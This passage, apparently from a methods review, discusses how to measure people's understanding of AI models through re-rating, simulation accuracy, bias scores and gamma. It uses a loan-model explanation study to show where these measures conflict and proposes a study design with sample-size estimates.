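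Wilson suggests that students had applied the lesson to the new devices, so their ratings of those devices had little room to fall. This is possible, but nobody had rated the new devices in the first week, so students may have understood humidifiers and air conditioners less well than zippers. Either way, a researcher who uses re-rating to compare two AI models should not test both on the same people in a fixed order, since rating the first model may lower people's initial ratings of the second.

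A general loss of confidence can be reasonable. Someone who fails to explain a zipper might infer that they can't explain a speedometer either, and if most people overrate most of their knowledge, this inference will often make their ratings more accurate. But it will also lower ratings that were already accurate. For example, a lender who can predict one model well but has just failed to explain another may start to doubt their understanding of the first.

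### Whether worse explanations lead to bigger falls

People who discover gaps in their knowledge should lower their ratings most for the things they explain worst. Wilson and Marsh tested this by counting the causal links in each explanation, meaning places where one part acts on another, and by asking people what percentage of a complete explanation they thought they had given.

In Wilson's analysis of the same experiment, both measures predicted the fall for devices that students had explained. When a student judged one of their explanations to be 25 percentage points less complete than another, their rating for that device fell by about 0.9 points more. An explanation with five fewer causal links went with a fall about 0.4 points larger. For devices that students hadn't explained, no measure of explanation quality significantly predicted the fall.

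This is some evidence that people notice the gaps in the particular thing they explained, but the measure more strongly linked to the fall is another self-assessment, which students made after their second ratings. Someone who had just lowered their rating for a toaster might have called their explanation incomplete to match. The count of causal links doesn't have this weakness, but it did not predict the fall in Wilson's second experiment once the analysis allowed the relationship to vary from person to person. Two of the self-assessed measures still did: the percentage, and how strongly students agreed that they had included all the important parts.

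It is also uncertain whether the relationship is really absent for unexplained devices. Students' average judgment of how complete their explanations were had an estimated effect about half as large for unexplained devices as for explained ones, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to above the estimate for explained devices. With 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

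Meyers's thesis took a more direct approach, using ChatGPT to grade people's explanations. People's ratings of their understanding fell further when their initial rating was high relative to the quality of their explanation, but this pattern held only for the thing they had explained. Meyers therefore favours a two-effects model, in which failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and also makes them feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most other things.

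Part of this relationship comes from the arithmetic. Meyers compared

fall = first rating − second rating

with

overestimate = first rating − quality of the explanation.

The first rating is used to calculate both the fall and the overestimate. Someone who carelessly marks 6 instead of 5 adds a point to each, so the two will correlate even if people learned nothing from trying to explain. This could also account for the lack of correlation between the overestimate and falls in ratings of other things, since those falls don't include that first rating. A better test would be whether the second rating follows the quality of the explanation more closely than the first does.

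### A question that changes meaning

People may also give a lower rating the second time because they now understand the question differently. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people rating how well they understand a device may first think about how to use it, then realize when asked for a step-by-step explanation that the researcher meant its mechanism.

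The same could easily happen with a chatbot. Someone who uses one every day may rate the statement "I understand how the model works" at 6, meaning they know what to type and what to expect. If a researcher then asks them to explain how it produces an answer, they may lower their rating to 2. Both ratings might be accurate answers to different questions, in which case the four-point drop doesn't correct an earlier overestimate.

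Scale training reduces this problem. From the beginning of the loan study, the description of level 4 mentioned the relative importance of details, so a person who chose that level and then realised they couldn't rank the details had misjudged their own understanding. Descriptions can't remove the problem completely, since someone who has never seen two details interact may not grasp what the description of level 7 means.

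Copying out an explanation may raise people's standards too, because it shows them how much a full account contains. If so, the fall that Meyers et al. found in the copying group may be similar to what Schmude and colleagues found in interviews about the Austrian employment algorithm, where people learned more but gave the same rating because they now expected more of themselves. The fall then wouldn't show that people lower their ratings whenever they are asked to rate themselves a second time.

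### Asking again

Some evidence suggests that repeated asking is not enough to lower ratings. People in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments hardly changed their ratings for facts and procedures when asked again. In the online loan study, the average stayed between 4.61 and 4.75 through three ratings in a row, then dropped by a point as soon as people saw their results, so repetition is an unlikely cause of that drop. Repetition could still have contributed to the fall of 0.65 in the group with a moderator, which came at their second rating.

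People may also lower a rating because they guess that the researcher wants them to. Being asked to explain something and then reconsider the rating strongly hints that it was too high. The hint is weaker for things people didn't explain, but ratings for those fell too, so guessing can't easily account for both falls unless people thought they were supposed to lower every rating.

Regression to the mean, which Wilson raises as another possibility, can produce a fall only if the researcher selects for high first ratings, for example by re-testing only people who said they understood the model well. Regression pulls unusually low ratings up as well as unusually high ones down, so if the researcher includes everyone and every item, the two roughly cancel out and the average doesn't move.

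Wilson and Marsh cite experiments by Johnson and colleagues (2016) in which people who reflected carefully on how they would explain something lowered their ratings, but by less than people who wrote the explanation down. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a change in the question matters, because both groups had to think about the mechanism. Writing seems to lower ratings further, probably because it is harder to skip a missing step on paper.

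The evidence best supports the view that the fall reflects both insight into particular gaps and a broader loss of confidence, though researchers have not yet worked out the proportions. Findings for household devices may not hold for AI models. Participants in XAI studies have usually had ten minutes with the model, compared with the years most people have spent using a can opener, and may be more willing to change their minds about it.

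### When a fall shows overconfidence

The limits of re-rating are easiest to see when ratings and test scores are in the same units. Suppose three lenders each expect to predict six of eight decisions correctly. After trying to explain the model, they each lower their estimate to three, then take the test.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Test score | Fall | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
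| Lender 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +3 | 0 |
| Lender 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | +1 | −2 |
| Lender 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The fall is the same for all three, because

fall = bias before − bias after.

Lender 1 was overconfident and corrected their estimate. Lender 2 was slightly overconfident but lowered their estimate too far, which left it less accurate than before they tried to explain the model. Lender 3 started with an accurate estimate and then lowered it. A researcher who had only the estimates would say that the attempt had exposed the same illusion of understanding in all three.

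A fall in self-ratings measures a change in self-assessed understanding. It is evidence of overconfidence only if the later rating is closer to the understanding people demonstrate on a test. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that people's first ratings are biased upward, and a study by Sloman and Rabb (2016), cited by Wilson, independently supports this. People in the study claimed to understand invented phenomena better when they heard that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easily available. Nobody can understand a phenomenon that doesn't exist, so the increase was unjustified. But even if first ratings are often too high, that doesn't show that a particular second rating is right.

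In the loan study, we can't tell how far the ratings of 4.75 and 3.64 were from people's actual understanding, because the ratings and the test scores are in different units. Many people had probably overrated themselves at 4.75, since the test scores were low and most people lowered their rating after seeing their own score. That last rating can't confirm this by itself, because people could have turned a score of two out of eight into a rating of 2 or 3 without any new insight into the model.

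The study also had no group that rated its understanding again without explaining anything or taking a test. Everyone went through the same stages in the same order, so the effect of each stage is mixed up with the effects of time, repeated ratings and whatever people had learned by then. Researchers could separate these by randomly assigning people to different tasks between the two ratings.

| Task between the ratings | What it would mean if ratings fell as much as after explaining the model |
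|---|---|
| An unrelated puzzle of the same length | Time or a repeated question lowers ratings |
| Explaining how a zipper works | The fall is a general loss of confidence |
| Copying out a full explanation of a different model | People have learned how much a full explanation contains |
| Explaining a model with one simple rule that they know | Any request for an explanation makes people doubt themselves |

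If self-ratings fall more among people who explain the loan model than among people in the copying group, the difference would be specific to that model. In the experiments by Meyers et al., subtracting the copying group's fall would leave about half of the total, though the proportion might be quite different for an AI.

To find out whether the remaining fall is a correction, the researcher could ask everyone, before and after the task, how many of the next 20 outputs they expect to predict correctly. Everyone would then take the test, without seeing any results until the end. If the second estimates are closer to the scores, explaining the model has improved people's calibration. The researcher should use absolute accuracy to check that individual estimates are off by less, as well as the average, because errors like Lender 3's can offset errors like Lender 1's in an average.

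A study could still show people their results if it split the test into two halves. After the first half, some people would see how many outputs they had predicted correctly and others would not, and everyone would estimate their score on the second half. With the loan model, this would show whether people whose self-ratings drop from 4.75 to 3.64 after seeing their results can better predict how they will do on the next eight applicants, or have only learned how they did on the last eight.

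## Which measure fits which question, and do they agree?

Testing whether an explanation taught people anything requires a different measure from testing whether people will trust their own understanding too much. The table shows the question each of the four measures fits and what can distort its results.

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs | What can move it for the wrong reasons | Needs an outside test of understanding? |
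|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | How often can people predict the model? | Predictions for new cases, and the model's outputs | Guessing, leaked answers, knowledge of the topic, choice of cases | It is the test |
| Bias score | Do people expect to predict the model more often than they can? | An estimated score or percentage confidence, and a test score in the same unit | Choice of cases, limits of the confidence scale, luck | Yes |
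| Gamma | Can people tell which of their predictions, or which parts of the model, they have right? | Many judgments and results from each person | Ties, guessing, too few cases | Yes |
| Re-rating | Does explaining the model, or seeing test results, change how well people say they understand it? | Two ratings on one scale, with a task in between | Being asked twice, a general loss of confidence, a change in what the question means | No |

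Re-rating is the only measure that works without an outside test. This advantage matters less for an AI model than for a zipper, because researchers can check test answers against the model itself.

In Truss and colleagues' study of AI-written texts, the gain in rated understanding was 0.38 points among the 75 people whose attention the researchers had verified, about the same as in the whole group. Careless answers therefore don't explain the gain, but because the study collected ratings and had no test, the gain shows only how well people felt they understood.

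### The loan study scored four ways

In their loan study, Chromik and colleagues collected repeated ratings, eight predictions from each person, and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each one. They did not report all four measures, so the scores below are newly calculated from their published averages.

| | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ratings, from after the SHAP explanations to after the results | 4.75 − 3.64 = 1.11 points | 4.60 − 3.73 = 0.87 points |
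| Simulation accuracy | 2.66 of 8 = 33% | 2.85 of 8 = 36% |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 1.86 of 8 = 23% | 1.86 of 8 = 23% |
| Naive bias score | 62.5% − 33.25% = +29 | 60% − 35.6% = +24 |
| Gamma | not possible from the averages | not possible from the averages |

The bias scores are not valid because the ratings and the test scores are in different units. The calculation treats a rating of 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%. Dividing the online rating by 7 would give a bias of +35, and using the last rating instead of the earlier one would give +11.

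Calculating gamma requires each person's confidence in each of their answers. Chromik and colleagues published the average confidence and the share of right answers for each question. Those figures could show whether people were more confident on questions that more people got right, but not whether any one person was more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Even with the full data, someone with three right answers out of eight has only 15 pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, and many would be ties on a five-point confidence scale.

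People online were more confident in their predictions than people with a moderator, and their predictions were further from the model's. If both groups used the confidence scale in the same way, the online group was more overconfident, whatever percentages we assign to the ends of the scale.

### When the measures contradict each other

Re-rating gives the opposite result. After people wrote an explanation of the model, their ratings of their own understanding fell by 0.65 points with a moderator and by only 0.14 online. If this drop measured overconfidence, the group with a moderator would have been more overconfident.

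The predictions and confidence ratings are better evidence here. At best, a fall shows how much of their overconfidence people have noticed, and the online group seems to have noticed very little until they saw their results.

Online participants who correctly predicted the model on five of eight questions still lowered their ratings on average, while those with a moderator who got four right kept theirs steady. Someone who guesses gets five or more right only about 2% of the time, so most of the online participants who scored five had probably learned something about the model. Their test scores are better evidence of this than their lower ratings.

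It is harder to say whether they were wrong to lower their ratings, because it depends on how many right answers they expected. Chromik and colleagues suspect that people online expected more of themselves, but didn't ask for predicted scores. Some of the high scores were also lucky. If everyone had a one-in-three chance on each question, about nine of the 107 would get five or more right.

The same conflict can arise when people can use a rule but not state it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 11 of the 23 people who predicted best from fully correct heatmaps couldn't say what the AI was looking for. If they tried to explain the AI and then rated their understanding again, they would probably give a lower rating. Whether that rating would be more accurate depends on whether the question was about explaining the AI or predicting it.

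Bias and gamma can also disagree without either being wrong. *Measure for Measure* compares ten calibration scores calculated from the same data, namely whether people thought each answer was right and whether it was. The scores were best described by two underlying qualities, sensitivity (how well people recognise their right answers) and specificity (how well they recognise their wrong ones).

Suppose two lenders each predict a model's decision for 60 applicants and get 40 right, marking each prediction "sure" or "unsure".

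| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions marked "sure" | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Wrong predictions marked "unsure" | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Judgments that were correct | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Bias, counting "sure" as a claim to be right | +17 points | −10 points |
| Gamma | .59 | .69 |

Each lender correctly judged whether their prediction was right in 42 cases. Lender 1 is overconfident and would act on 14 wrong predictions, compared with six for Lender 2. Lender 2 is underconfident and would spend time checking 12 right ones. Lender 2's judgment is more useful if acting on a wrong prediction does a lot of harm, and Lender 1's is more useful if checking takes a lot of time. A single calibration score would not show this trade-off.

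### Does asking people to judge themselves change what they learn?

All the measures except simulation accuracy require people to judge themselves, which can affect how well they do, an effect psychologists call reactivity. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 175 experiments with 15,079 adults, found that people remembered material slightly better, by 0.22 standard deviations, if they had predicted their own recall right after studying it. The gain was 0.44 for related word pairs, while unrelated pairs showed a small loss of 0.09. There were signs of publication bias towards gains, so the true average gain may be smaller.

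Double, Tran and Goldwater (2025), in *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery*, used a task closer to learning how a model works. They had 63 people sort drawings of three vertical lines into "blickets" and "snargs", with feedback after each drawing. In one category, the lines got steadily longer or steadily shorter across the drawing, and in the other they didn't. The colours of the lines were an easier but less reliable clue. After each of 72 practice drawings, about half the participants also rated how likely they were to sort drawings correctly on a later test.

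On test drawings where only the lengths gave the answer, people who had made these ratings did 0.68 standard deviations worse than the others. They also did worse when the colours pointed to the wrong category. The same happened in a second experiment with 40 people. In a third, with 200 people, the colours carried no information, and both groups got 56% right. Double and colleagues conclude that repeated ratings push people towards whatever brings quick success, rather than damaging their ability to find a rule.

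A lender studying the loan model faces a similar choice, because credit history is an obvious clue while interactions between details are hard to find. Repeatedly being asked "How well will you do?" might encourage the lender to rely on credit history alone. The evidence is limited, because the first two experiments were small and nobody has run an equivalent one with an AI model. Confidence ratings may have the same effect. Double and colleagues cite their earlier study of 710 people, in which rating confidence after every answer made people less likely to apply a rule to ambiguous new items.

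Judgments at other times seem less likely to change performance. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* reports that judging their understanding after a delay did not directly benefit readers. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children’s Academic Assessment Performance?* describes a three-year study of schoolchildren in which rating their confidence during tests did not change their performance.

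The risk is greater when people decide for themselves how long to study. According to *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, people who judge their learning choose to restudy more of the material. In the loan study, the online group rated their understanding before exploring the explanations and the group with a moderator did not, which may also have led the two groups to explore differently.

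Making a judgment can also inflate gamma. If people judge how well they know a word pair by trying to recall it, a successful attempt strengthens the memory and makes them more likely to remember the pair on the test. Spellman and colleagues show with a simulation that people who are worse at judging what they have learned can appear more accurate as a result. Someone who checks their understanding of a model by recalling its rule for salaried applicants may likewise remember that rule better, especially if they can't see the explanation during the test.

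### A study that collects all four measures

A researcher could collect all four measures in one session. With the loan model, it might go like this:

1. Everyone studies a table of applicants with the model's estimates but no explanations, then predicts the estimates for 20 new applicants without feedback. This is the baseline.
2. Everyone studies the SHAP explanations. Nobody rates anything during this stage.
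3. Everyone rates their understanding from 1 to 7 and estimates how many of the next 30 ordinary applicants they will predict correctly.
4. The researcher randomly assigns people to explain the model in writing, explain how a zipper works, or copy out a text that explains nothing.
5. Everyone gives the rating and the estimate again.
6. Everyone predicts the model's estimates for the 30 ordinary applicants and then for 30 more whom the researcher chose because they are borderline or unusual. They give a percentage confidence for each prediction and see no results until the end.

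An extra group takes the same tests but gives no ratings, estimates or confidence judgments. If its members predict the model as well as everyone else, asking for these probably didn't change what people learned.

Estimates should cover only the ordinary applicants, drawn at random, because borderline cases would inflate the bias score. The borderline applicants can still show whether people are less confident on the cases they more often get wrong. All groups have to see the same mix of applicants, since Rahnev notes that mixing difficulty levels can strongly affect scores for how well confidence tracks accuracy.

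In *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005) point out that early experiments with readers often had only one question per text, which some people might have answered without reading it. The baseline addresses this concern. They also note that readers can't predict their scores if they and the researcher mean different things by understanding, so people in the loan study should see a sample question before they make their first estimate. The researcher would also need a group that kept studying the estimates alone, to allow for the effect of practice.

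When people are asked to place the model's estimate in one of five ranges, a random guess has only a 20% chance of being right. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2022), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, warn that lucky guesses distort measures of ordering more for low scorers than for high scorers.

The copying task follows Meyers et al., whose control group copied a description of a bedroom. Nobody could have learned from that text what a full explanation contains, yet the group's ratings still fell by 0.19 points. Ratings of the device that people had tried to explain fell by 0.36, so explaining it accounts for only 0.17 points of that drop.

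### How many cases and how many people

The usual way to test whether people can tell what they know is to calculate a gamma for each person and check whether the average is above zero. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues (2014), in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy*, show that this test often detects an ability people don't have. They simulated experiments with 20 to 80 people and 10 to 70 items, in which people's judgments had no overall relation to what they remembered. The test should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but in the worst cases the rate was over 30%.

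The false positives arise because everyone judges the same items. Suppose people's confidence is generally unrelated to whether they predict a model correctly, but a test happens to include a few applicants who look easy to predict and are. Most participants will then have a positive gamma, and adding participants only makes the researcher more certain of the wrong conclusion. Adding applicants helps because such coincidences even out.

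In the simulations, a hierarchical model that includes both people and cases kept false positives close to 5% and was usually about as good at detecting a real relationship. For the loan study, the researcher could use the hierarchical model described earlier and let the slope relating confidence to correctness differ for the group that explained the AI model. The difference in slope would show whether explaining the AI model helped people tell which predictions to trust. All groups need to see the same applicants, because Murayama and colleagues found false positives when two conditions used different items, even with many items. The researcher could also draw each person's 60 applicants from a larger pool, so that the result depends less on which applicants are in the test.

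The table shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, based on the spread of individual scores in earlier studies. For bias, the standard deviation was about 20 percentage points in the first ChatGPT experiment by Fernandes et al. For falls in ratings, it was about 1.15 points for the devices people explained in the second experiment by Meyers et al.

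| Difference between two groups | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points in bias | 60 |
| 5 percentage points in bias | 240 |
| Half a point in the fall in ratings | 80 |
| 0.17 points in the fall in ratings, as in Meyers et al. | 700 |
| 0.22 standard deviations in test performance between people who judge themselves and people who don't | 320 |

Meyers et al. recruited between 240 and 327 people for each experiment, enough to detect a small fall in one group's ratings. Detecting a slightly larger fall in one group than in another takes far more people, so a researcher with a limited budget should make bias the main outcome.

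Groups of 60 would be enough to find a large difference in bias, but not to rule out a small effect of asking for judgments. In the online loan study, people took about 25 seconds per prediction, so the 80 predictions in this design would take just over half an hour.

The design can't give a dependable score for one person's ability to tell which predictions to trust. Rahnev's advice of at least 100 answers per person applies to studies that compare individuals. Researchers who compare conditions within the same people can use less reliable scores if the scores are precise. One person's bias score is also uncertain because, although average confidence hardly changes from day to day, someone who can predict half of a model's outputs will often score between 40% and 60% on 30 cases.

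M-Ratio is also less reliable when people get fewer answers right. According to simulations in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a person's M-Ratio is fairly reliable with 400 to 600 answers if they get 80% right. If they get 60% right, M-Ratios from one occasion and the next correlate at only about .6, even with 1,000 answers. At the pace of the online loan study, 400 predictions would take two and three-quarter hours, and 1,000 would take almost seven.
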